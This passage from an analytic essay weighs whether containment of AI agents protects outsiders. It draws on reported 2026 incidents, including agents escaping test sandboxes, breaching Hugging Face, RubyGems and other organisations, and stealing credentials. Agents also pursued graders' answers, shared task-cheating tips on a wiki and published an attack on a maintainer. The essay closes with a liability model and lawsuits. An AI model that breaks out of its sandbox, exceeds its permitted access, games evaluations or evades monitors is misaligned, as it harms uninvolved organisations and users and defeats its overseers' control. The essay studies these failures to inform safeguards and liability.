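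Sage changed the rules only after the recipients complained, although there had been an earlier warning. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in which the agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained errors, but many never reached their intended recipients because the agents had invented most of the addresses. Binksmith later acknowledged that Sage should probably have acted when the agents began writing to organisations.

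A cap on each agent's messages would have helped here, because one organisation ran all the agents. It would do much less if the messages came from many deployers. Suppose a thousand firms each run an agent that sends a well-known programmer one polite email a month. Each firm would see only one harmless message a month in its records, but the programmer would receive about 33 a day and, at two minutes each, spend more than an hour a day on them.

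Volunteer projects are exposed to this kind of harm because they invite strangers to contribute. MJ Rathbun attempted a task that matplotlib had set aside for beginners. To give a newcomer some practice, Shambaugh had spent more time describing the task, working out the solution and measuring the benefit than he would have needed to make the change himself. He considers that effort wasted on an AI agent. The maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth having, so the project gained nothing from the agent's work.

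Public services also have to process whatever agents send them. Willison quotes an account of an agent that ran a café and applied to the police for permission for outdoor seating. It submitted a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. When it made mistakes with its orders, it often sent suppliers several emails marked "EMERGENCY". Willison thinks this was worse than the email to Pike, because other people had to spend time correcting the agent's errors. One bad sketch is a minor nuisance, but if thousands of businesses automated their applications, people with sound applications would wait longer.

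### Failures that spread between agents

Several agents can also harm an outsider together while each stays within its limits. Suppose a supplier's agent wrongly marks a boot as discontinued. The retailer's agent buys the remaining stock, three rivals' agents notice the shortage and raise their prices, and a shopper pays $20 extra for a boot that is still in production. Each agent responded sensibly to the information it had. The retailer's containment detects no violation because the retailer's agent placed an ordinary order with a listed supplier.

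*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* recommends analysing such chains before deployment, because one agent's failure or misconfiguration can set off failures in agents that depend on it. Investigating afterwards is difficult because the relevant logs may belong to another company, and the agents may have acted too fast for anyone to review. Even a single agent can be hard to follow. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

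When Ars Technica covered the attack on Shambaugh, it published quotations that he had never written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. Shambaugh suspects that somebody asked an AI tool to collect quotations from his blog, which blocks such tools, and that the tool invented some when it couldn't read the page. The agent that attacked him didn't cause this error directly, since people at Ars Technica chose to publish the article. But if Shambaugh's guess is right, he was misquoted partly because the barrier around his blog worked.

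Spreading failures could also disturb whole markets. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. No single firm controls the boundary of such a sandbox. How easily trouble spreads from it into the human economy depends on the choices of everyone involved, and perhaps nobody can see the state of the whole system. Sealing the sandbox completely would make it useless, because the agents have to do business with people and ordinary firms.

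Tomašev and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse usually attributed to automated trading, as a warning. The crash is evidence that automated systems can amplify one another's reactions. But trading algorithms are much simpler than AI agents and operate in unusually fast markets, so we can't infer from the crash how likely this is among shopping agents.

### Limits that protect outsiders, and what they cost

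A defender of containment could reply that these deployers chose the wrong limits. A firm can restrict whom its agent writes to, how much it spends and what it publishes, and can require a person to approve any irreversible action. These limits protect outsiders, but they also prevent some of the work the firm wanted the agent to do.

After the complaints, Binksmith told AI Village's agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. A firm that enforced this rule would spare people like Pike any unsolicited email. The retailer's agent could still answer complaints, but it couldn't ask a new supplier for a quote. The rule also wouldn't have protected the customer whose order history was sent to the owner of the leaking boots, because the boots' owner had written first.

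AI Village's rule was also only an instruction. Willison at first thought Sage should have disabled the email accounts instead. He then realised that the agents, which had free use of a computer and the web, could find other ways to send email. Reliably limiting whom they emailed would therefore mean restricting their web access as well, but Sage wanted agents that could act in the real world.

Spending limits are easier to keep in place because they protect the buyer's own money. A daily cap of $2,000 would stop the runaway chair order after 20 chairs. But the retailer may raise its cap before Christmas, when the agent has to restock quickly. And no cap can reveal that the agent never meant to keep the 450 pairs of boots it cancelled.

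A firm can hold each post or software update until a person approves it. This would have spared Shambaugh if the operator had read the attack and decided against it. But the operator wanted less supervision. The blog was meant to let the operator read about the agent's work instead of receiving messages from it, and approving every post would have brought back the work of supervising it. Shambaugh quotes the security writer Dania Durnas, who says of OpenClaw, "It's only useful when it's dangerous." That is too strong for the retailer's agent, which could still track parcels and draft replies under tight restrictions, but it is closer to the truth for an agent that is supposed to take part in public projects on its own.

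Human approval takes the reviewer's time and delays the work. If the retailer's agent writes 200 messages a night and each takes 30 seconds to check, the reviewer spends 100 minutes on them, and customers wait until morning for an answer. AI Village had this kind of delay just after the email ban. Its agents began building a web form where people could ask for help, which respected other people's wishes far better than the emails had. AI Digest reports that the agents sent Binksmith a detailed request for approval and spent the afternoon checking for his reply, but none came.

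Deployers can remove a limit that gets in their way. Adam and colleagues predict that users are "sure to disable" blanket restrictions, such as a sandbox with no network access, to get their work done. They offer no measurements, but the prediction is plausible whenever a restriction blocks the user's own task and the harm it prevents would fall on someone else.

More precise limits could reduce the temptation. Adam and colleagues propose analysing a tool's code to find everything it can do to files and networks, and putting a small sandbox around each of those operations. The sandbox's rules could change with each request, so an agent might be allowed to publish an ordinary project but not one containing a private key. They have tried a prototype on one real tool server. They aim to protect the user's data and the machine that runs the tool, and they assume somebody has already written a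 suitable policy. The retailer would need to include outsiders in that policy to protect them.

Even then, it would be hard to write access rules against some harms. A sandbox can check where a message is going and which files are attached, but not whether an accusation in it is true. A second model could review the wording, although it might not have the facts either. The retailer could stop the coordinated pricing by having a person set prices without looking at rivals' shops. It would then give up information it values and perhaps some profit, while the other three shops' agents could carry on as before.

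Outsiders can also set their own limits. Mayer Brown notes that some websites are adopting terms of use that exclude AI agents, and expects disputes over whether agents have violated them. Such rules apply only to the sites and projects an outsider controls. Matplotlib's requirement for human involvement kept code by the agent MJ Rathbun out of the library, but matplotlib had no control over the website where the agent published its attack.

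## Cases in which AI agents reached other organisations' systems

MJ Rathbun and the AI Village agents harmed outsiders through access that somebody had given them. During 2026, agents also got into other organisations' systems that nobody had given them access to. AI companies were training or testing most of these agents, so the incidents mainly concern containment by developers. Incidents in which a barrier failed or was missing don't support premise (2), which is about harm while containment works as designed. They may instead show how much outsiders depend on containment.

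### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, published on 26 August, is the fullest account of any of these incidents. OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking skills with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The agents worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it puts on its products so that it could see the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

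The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck went looking for the answers and guessed that Hugging Face might host them. According to OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the right answer but believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader didn't check this, so the intrusion didn't raise their scores.

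Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the servers that process datasets for its live service. They gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, databases and staff messaging, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

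The agents also affected account holders at outside services, who had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. They copied private data that users had stored on Hugging Face and placed some of it in public datasets. They took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. For about five days they also kept stolen material in someone's account at another service, which OpenAI doesn't name. Modal said its own platform was intact, and OpenAI found no further effect on the unnamed service.

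Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, through monitoring that uses AI models to separate real warnings from noise. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but the company didn't know whose. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement. Its staff worked around the clock, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside investigators. The company also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, which passed some of the work on to them. It found no tampering with public models and datasets.

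Safeguards on other companies' commercial models made Hugging Face's investigation harder. Hugging Face wanted AI help with a log of more than 17,000 actions, but the first models it tried rejected the material because it contained real attack commands. It switched to a freely downloadable model on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

### Warnings before the breach

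OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried and failed to reach the internet. Other agents had succeeded by 26 May, and around then an internal team saw some of the forbidden access and an agent exchanging unauthorised messages with others. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't have to stop.

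By then, agents had administrator control of an internal service that supplied software packages. They used it so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. This time OpenAI reacted quickly. An alert on 5 July led responders to discover the takeover, and that day they took the service offline and withdrew the agents' credentials. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July.

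The day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own systems set off another investigation, and within six hours responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. This was nine days after the breach began and about eight weeks after the internal team's sighting. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

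These dates suggest that a company responds faster when its own systems are damaged. OpenAI let the run continue in June, when nothing had broken, but acted within a day when its own service went down. OpenAI's first call to Hugging Face was about its own data.

But the June alert also concerned OpenAI's own network, so the two responses show how OpenAI handled a warning and an outage, not how it weighed harm to itself against harm to outsiders. Nobody investigating at OpenAI seems to have known before 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and they told Hugging Face the same day they found out.

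The dates fit better with the explanation that firms notice harm to their own systems sooner, and so would respond to it sooner even if they cared equally about harm to others. OpenAI had monitoring tools on its own network but not on Hugging Face's. Similarly, the retailer's staff would know by morning if its agent crashed the stock system, but if the agent broke into a supplier's system, they might not know until the supplier called.

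OpenAI was also not always quick to notice damage to its own systems. On 13 July, agents forged new administrator credentials for OpenAI's package service, and the next alert came six days later. On 19 July, they gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that the secrets included credentials from the monitoring tool. OpenAI had to rebuild the affected systems and later stopped all work with the research model.

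OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products, but its research systems and several outsiders were harmed. The same barrier failed to protect both Hugging Face and OpenAI, which doesn't fit a version of premise (1) in which containment reliably protects the firm that runs the agent.

Most of the evidence about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The company commissioned an independent analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excludes the decision of 27 June. OpenAI's own accounts of the early signals also differ. Its technical report says the signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the shorter account published the same day says they "should have". More evidence may emerge, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company.

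### Test environments left connected to the internet

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. O'Neill and Ghaffary's *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed. According to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*, Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, identified the incidents the next day and informed the organisations on 27 July.

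The security firm Irregular built these tests, in which Claude had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines were online, which Anthropic blames on a misunderstanding with Irregular.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that, in the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 confused the fictional company in its test with a real one of the same name. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It kept going after concluding that the company was probably real. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude took that company's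 credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

An internal research model caused the third breach, but it stopped once it identified the system it had reached as live. Since no barrier made it stop, the model's alignment, rather than containment, protected the organisation from further damage.

Irregular was also running a security evaluation for Meta when one of Meta's models got unintended internet access and exploited a weakness in an outside service. According to IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*, Irregular said this was not a sandbox escape. That may be accurate, but the distinction made no difference to the owner of the outside service.

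The newsletter AI Central's *The Tireless Threat* reports that in May, Google's model Gemini got into three companies' systems during a hacking test with an internet connection that should have been off. Here too, a fictional target shared its name with a real company. Google disclosed the incident on 18 September, about four months later.

Much of this harm could have been avoided without any advance in containment, by checking that the test machines were offline and choosing fictional names that no real company used.

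### Agents on ordinary office tasks

Hacking tests are unusual because the developer asks the model to break into something. But in May, OpenAI's agents were filling in spreadsheets and writing reports when they also caused trouble at RubyGems, a community-run library from which programmers download Ruby code. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* reports that the agents uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems had to stop accepting new users for four days.

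The agents were looking for documents such as British councils' meeting papers, which anyone could have downloaded. They also tried to steal other users' RubyGems keys, which would have let them publish packages in those users' names. The RubyGems team found no evidence that they succeeded, though researchers who later studied the incident couldn't rule it out.

RubyGems' security team noticed at once and announced the attack on 12 May, but it didn't know who was responsible. In September, researchers at the non-profit Nightingale Collective attributed the attack to OpenAI. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) summarises their evidence. Many of the packages had "oai" in their names or author details. OpenAI had already admitted that agents on a wiki were its own, and the RubyGems agents had sought similar files by similar methods. Willison found this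 similarity the more convincing evidence.

OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, so the attribution no longer depends on the researchers alone. But its account still differs from theirs. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, OpenAI said the agents were carrying out "benign tasks" and retrieving public information, and didn't mention the attempt on users' keys. The researchers understood from people at RubyGems that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible. As Willison says, either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs, or it knew and kept quiet.

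The wiki was DseWiki, a German site for programmers. According to Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to it in May and used it to swap tips on cheating at their tasks. Outside researchers made this public too, in early September.

AI agents also reached government systems. AI Central reports that Transluce, an independent AI research lab, documented attempts by OpenAI's agents to extract data from several institutions, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that one agent had got into a database of statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent reached some files that weren't public and saved others on an internal server. The agents' activity went back to at least March, and OpenAI told the Australian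 authorities on 10 September. The files belonged to a statistics service, and AI Central doesn't report that the agent obtained patients' medical records.

OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had posted 53 images from its users on public hosting sites. Its systems can no longer match the images to the accounts that uploaded them, so the company can't notify the users affected.

### Intrusions from September to December

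Other organisations' agents were responsible for some of the later cases. On 30 October, WorkOS, which sells software tools to developers, noticed an unusual number of queries to its customer records. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), a summary of the company's security bulletins, dates the first unauthorised access to 25 October. WorkOS disclosed the breach on 2 November. A security researcher then came forward to say that his agent had left its sandbox during a test and had never been meant to touch WorkOS. The customers whose records the agent took had no connection with his experiment.

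The researcher, who was not a frontier developer, was using ARTEX, a framework that turns AI models into agents for testing security. An individual with such a tool can therefore cause the same kind of accident as a large AI company, probably with far fewer people watching.

The security startup Cathedral said that in October its agents found ways into the sales, personnel and IT systems of the AI company Anthropic in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed limited access, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

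In other cases, nobody has identified the agent's operator. In September, Spain's data protection authority announced its first report of a breach blamed on an agent acting on its own. According to the victim, the agent logged into a company's network, altered personal records and reached invoices. The authority stressed that it had no other account so far (Help Net Security, *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, 2026). In December, Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, blocked an agent trying to get its cloud credentials. Related attacks succeeded at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

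If somebody sent these agents out to steal, outsiders could not count on containment to protect them, because the operator would have no reason to confine the agents. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that other attackers used ARTEX against South Korean banks. Against deliberate attacks, outsiders have to rely on their own defences and on whatever the model's developer does to prevent misuse.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

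Four of the accidents have dates clear enough to compare:

| Case | Who was hurt | Who noticed the intrusion first | When the victim learned whose agent it was | The barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face, some of its users and account holders at two other services | Hugging Face | Nine days after the breach began | Failed |
| Anthropic's tests | Three organisations and others that ran the malicious package | Anthropic, in a later review | Three to four months after the earliest breach | Missing |
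| OpenAI and RubyGems | RubyGems and people who wanted to join it | RubyGems | Four months after the attack, from outside researchers | Unclear |
| The researcher and WorkOS | WorkOS and its customers | WorkOS | Within 12 days of the first access | Failed, by the researcher's account |

In three of the four cases, the victim noticed the intrusion before the operator linked it to its own agents. These victims were technology companies or projects with security staff, and the intrusions left obvious signs, such as a flood of packages or a surge in queries. Claude's intrusions were less obvious, and the victims missed them completely. A small firm without monitoring would probably have missed the more obvious ones too.

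A victim that detects an intrusion also needs to know who was behind it. RubyGems knew about the attack within hours, but for four months it had nobody to ask what the agents had taken or to bill for the disruption. The operator of the price site likewise could see a flood of queries but not the account behind it. The missing information is usually in the records of whoever ran the agent, who may not check them. Anthropic had the logs from April onwards but searched them only after a competitor's embarrassment, and it acknowledged that it could have reviewed them more.

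In a contrasting case within Meta, an employee followed bad advice from an AI agent, which exposed company and user data to engineers who weren't authorised to see it. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that the exposure lasted a little over two hours and that Meta gave it the second-highest rating on its internal scale. One case can't establish how long such exposures usually last, and Meta says nobody mishandled user data. Still, Meta could see its own data and had people whose job was to respond. When an agent damages another organisation's system, each organisation holds only part of the evidence, and the two may not know about each other.

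### How far better containment would have helped

These incidents give some support to the view that containment leaves outsiders exposed. Hugging Face, RubyGems and the organisations that Claude entered bore much of the damage, though they had done nothing to cause it. The developers had built barriers partly to keep dangerous behaviour away from other people, but the barriers failed to prevent these incidents.

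But most of the accidents are poor evidence for premise (2), because containment wasn't working as designed. If Anthropic's test machines had been offline, as Anthropic believed they were, Claude couldn't have reached the three organisations. The same is true of the tests at Meta and Google. A working barrier would have protected these outsiders, even though they would never have known it was there. The incidents therefore count against premise (1) if it means that containment benefits only the firm.

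The RubyGems case may be an exception. Engadget reports that the agents had only partial access to the internet and that it isn't clear how they reached the site. If OpenAI had allowed them to contact RubyGems for a legitimate purpose, they misused a permitted destination and premise (2) applies. The retailer's agent would do the same if it booked vans on a site it was only supposed to use for tracking parcels. If RubyGems was off limits, this was another failed barrier.

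It is harder to say what would have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the package service after the outage, and agents were back on the internet within about two days. These escapes give some reason to doubt that containment can hold very capable models.

OpenAI has since extended a system that monitors models' written reasoning, and it estimates that the extended system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But OpenAI, whose own monitoring had failed, made this estimate with hindsight, after tuning its monitors to recognise this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the staff on call had an alert and let the run continue.

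OpenAI could also have closed the route through the package service. It had kept the service available because some tasks required the agents to install software. The retailer makes the same trade-off when it connects its agent to email. But OpenAI was testing hacking skills with the usual safeguards off, so leaving anything connected was much riskier. OpenAI removed the service from that environment after the incident.

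We also can't judge containment's overall record from its failures, because hardly anyone counts the incidents it prevents. When a sandbox blocks a connection, the agent usually tries something else and no outsider hears about it. OpenAI's report describes a few blocked attempts. After the package service was rebuilt, three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed. At Hugging Face, one GPT-5.6 agent tried to access a wider set of secrets and was denied. Perplexity's blocked attack became news, but mostly because attacks on two other companies had not been blocked.

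Only three incidents turned up among the 141,006 runs that Anthropic selected because Claude could have obtained internet access in them. This is some evidence of how often the models strayed, but very little evidence of how often containment stopped them. When Claude did no harm in a run, it may have solved the exercise without looking elsewhere and without any barrier stopping it.

The number of failures is uncertain too. Anthropic found its cases by going back to look for them, and outsiders found OpenAI's use of RubyGems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Companies that haven't searched their logs may have had incidents they don't know about, so a company with no reported incidents isn't necessarily safer than OpenAI or Anthropic.

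The accidents are also weak evidence about agents in ordinary businesses. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The retailer's agent would normally run with similar safeguards, and nobody would ask it to hack anything. It is also likely to be less capable than a developer's newest research model. But the retailer has no security team to examine its logs after a competitor reports an incident, and its suppliers may lack the monitoring to notice an intrusion and alert the retailer.

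## Who pays for harm to outsiders, and how that sets spending on containment

The retailer has no security team to check its agent's logs, perhaps because other people would bear much of the harm such a team might find. Premise (3) is the general claim that a firm pays for little of the harm its agents do to outsiders, so it doesn't buy containment to prevent that harm. How much a firm pays depends on law, contracts, insurance and reputation. A small model makes it easier to see how that amount affects what the firm spends on containment.

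### How a firm decides what to spend

Suppose a software company, much larger than the retailer, has an agent that maintains a free program hundreds of other businesses install. A damaging update from the agent would cost the company $20 million in repairs and lost sales of its other products, and would cost outsiders $480 million. All figures in this example are invented.

Each year the company spends *x* million dollars on containment, which lowers *p*(*x*), the chance of such an incident. It ends up paying a share *s* of whatever outsiders lose. If it cares only about its own costs, it chooses *x* to make this sum as small as possible:

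*x* + *p*(*x*) × (20 + *s* × 480)

The first term is the cost of containment, including any business the company gives up because its agent can do less. The second is the loss the company expects to bear. The chance of a breach is fixed in Choi's formula for external cost, but here the company can pay to reduce it.

Suppose that *p*(*x*) = 0.2/(1 + *x*). Without containment, the chance of an incident is 20% a year. Spending $1 million cuts it to 10%, but reaching 5% takes $3 million and reaching 2% takes $9 million. The company minimizes its total expected cost by spending until another dollar would reduce its expected losses by only a dollar. That happens when (1 + *x*)² equals 0.2 times the loss the company would bear from an incident, in millions of dollars. If it pays nothing to outsiders, it would bear $20 million, so (1 + *x*)² is 4 and it spends $1 million. If it also pays for all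 the harm to outsiders, it would bear $500 million, so (1 + *x*)² is 100 and it spends $9 million.

| What the company pays of the outside loss | Spending on containment ($ millions) | Chance of an incident | Expected harm to outsiders, before compensation ($ millions) | Total expected cost to everyone ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (*s* = 0) | 1 | 10% | 48 | 51 |
| A quarter (*s* = 0.25) | 4.3 | 3.8% | 18 | 23 |
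| All of it (*s* = 1) | 9 | 2% | 9.6 | 19 |

Most of the improvement comes from making the company pay for the first quarter of the harm to outsiders, partly because early spending is very effective on this curve. If the first few million spent on containment gave little protection, making the company pay a quarter might change much less.

Models of this kind go back to Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). They found that, for a broad range of curves, a firm should generally spend no more than 37% of its expected loss on security, according to the University of Maryland (2007). This ceiling applies only to the loss the firm counts. With *s* = 0 and no containment, the software company expects to lose $4 million a year, so its ceiling is about $1.5 million, however much outsiders stand to lose. In 2015, Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues added external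 costs to the model and found that they raise the best level of spending for society by at most 37% of the loss outsiders would otherwise expect.

The US government's Council of Economic Advisers wrote in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that the external costs of cyberattacks "may lead to rational underinvestment" by private firms.

### Barriers that protect everyone and backups that protect one firm

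Even when the software company pays outsiders nothing, it spends $1 million on containment to protect itself. That spending halves the chance of harming outsiders and cuts their expected loss from $96 million to $48 million. This happens because the model assumes a shared barrier, one that prevents the whole incident and so protects everyone. The closed network around a hacking test is a shared barrier, because agents that escape it can damage both the developer and other people, as OpenAI's agents did.

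Firms will therefore buy shared barriers, but too few or too weak ones. Premise (3) is wrong about these barriers if it means that firms won't buy any.

Backups protect only the company's own servers. If the company spent its $1 million on backups that halved its own expected loss, outsiders would still expect to lose $96 million. A company that pays nothing for harm to outsiders has no reason to prefer the sandbox to backups if both save it the same amount.

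Some protection for outsiders has to be bought separately and does nothing for the firm. The software company could employ people to warn every business that installed a bad update and help remove it. The retailer could cap its agent's price queries. Suppose spending *y* million on such protection reduces the outsiders' expected loss from 96 to 96/(1 + *y*). The company then minimises *y* + *s* × 96/(1 + *y*). If *s* is zero, the company gets no return on this spending and spends nothing, so premise (3) is right about this case.

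The company starts to buy separate protection once it expects to pay slightly more than 1% of the outside loss, because the first $1 million spent then saves it more than $1 million. It spends about $3.9 million if it expects to pay a quarter of the loss, and about $8.8 million if it expects to pay all of it. So a fairly small risk of having to pay can change what a firm does when the possible harm is very large.

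The prospect of paying for harm has less effect when the harm is smaller. If outsiders stood to lose only $10 million, the company would buy separate protection only if it expected to pay more than half of that. The price site and the programmers who receive unwanted emails are closer to this case. Their losses are real, but no company will build a filter for them because of a modest chance of a small claim.

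### Firms that cannot pay

A court can order the software company to pay $480 million, but the company may not have the money. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) concluded that people and firms who can't fully pay what they would legally owe take less care than they should, because they ignore the part of the harm they could never pay for.

If the software company can lose at most $100 million before it goes bankrupt, it treats an incident as a $100 million loss even under full liability, although the true loss is $500 million. It spends about $3.5 million on containment, less than a richer company would spend if it had to pay for only a quarter of the harm to outsiders. The total expected cost to everyone is about $26 million.

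A company's inability to pay for all the harm also affects which containment measures it wants. Suppose a measure can't prevent an incident but would reduce outsiders' losses from $480 million to $200 million. The company would lose its $100 million either way, so it has no financial reason to buy the measure, even though containment is meant to limit such damage.

Economists distinguish precautions that make accidents less likely from those that make them less severe. In some models, a party with too little money to pay for the harm it causes can take too much care. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this never happens when precautions reduce only the size of the harm.

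Shavell (2005) adds that parties who can't pay also take part in risky activities too often. Suppose the agent earns the software company $10 million a year. With the limit of 100, containment and the company's own expected losses come to about $8 million, so the company keeps the agent running. But the total cost to everyone is about $26 million, so people as a whole would be better off if the company wrote its updates without an agent.

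This problem is probably worst among small deployers. Neither the retailer nor a lone researcher like the one whose agent took WorkOS's customer records could pay for the damage from a faulty program installed across an industry. A richer firm can put itself in a similar position by running its agents through a subsidiary with few assets. The largest AI companies could pay for the damage from a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but not for a catastrophe.

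### What the law makes firms pay today

Nobody has a reliable figure for *s*. It depends on how often victims can identify the firm, how often their claims succeed, and how much of their losses they recover. If half of victims identified the firm, a quarter of that half won a claim, and the winners recovered 80% of their losses, the firm would pay 10% of the outside harm. The software company would then spend about $2.7 million on containment, and the total expected cost would be about $30 million.

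RubyGems shows how identification can fail, since it waited four months to learn whose agents had attacked it. The US government has since tried to shorten such delays. Kahn reported in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (2026) that in October the White House ordered Anthropic and other frontier developers to disclose any known incidents with rogue agents immediately and to help the affected organisations repair the damage. If the companies comply, outsiders will recover more from frontier developers, but the order doesn't help the price site find the retailer.

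Once a victim knows whom to sue, the most obvious claim is negligence. The victim must show that the firm failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that state law on such claims could already hold AI companies to account. So could the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive business practices, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

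But courts have had little chance to decide what reasonable containment is. Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026) that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question. American and British courts are also often reluctant to make someone compensate a stranger for a purely financial loss. The haulier who lost a day's work might therefore recover nothing, even if the retailer had been careless.

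The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes unauthorised access to computers. Ohm told the senators that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws, because legislators wrote that standard for human offenders. Intent is clear when someone orders an agent to break into a bank, but it is much harder to prove for the accidents of 2026, such as the break-in that a company's own staff discovered nine days later.

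### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In late September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws over the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face is not a party to the case. The complaint, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, calls OpenAI's "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" an unfair business practice, which is close to premise (3).

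The harm LASST claims is indirect. It says it had to divert staff and money from its normal work to explain the incident to regulators and the public. It wants a court order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and change how the company develops AI. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Even if LASST wins that order, the users whose data the agents copied won't receive compensation.

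California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law, and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents. No court has tested these allegations, and the figure doesn't mean that 80 attacks succeeded.

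California is seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation it proves. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each entity would owe $200,000. If it instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's log, each entity would owe about $44 million. The penalty would depend on the number of violations rather than on what outsiders lost, so a break-in that cost its victims $100 million could carry the same fine as one that cost them $1,000.

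A fine would still give OpenAI a reason to spend more on containment, although Hugging Face wouldn't receive the money. The state also wants the court to require monitoring and secure test environments. Such an order could affect spending more than the penalties would, because OpenAI would have to pay for those measures even if it expected to pay outsiders nothing.

Florida's attorney general made a broader request after the hacking incidents, asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party had approved. He had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, on grounds that included negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In its defence against LASST's suit, OpenAI says it published a technical report, slowed its AI development and held back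 a model that didn't meet its safety standards, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026).

### Bills that would raise the share

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026. MeriTalk reports that it would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that their agents could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop them.

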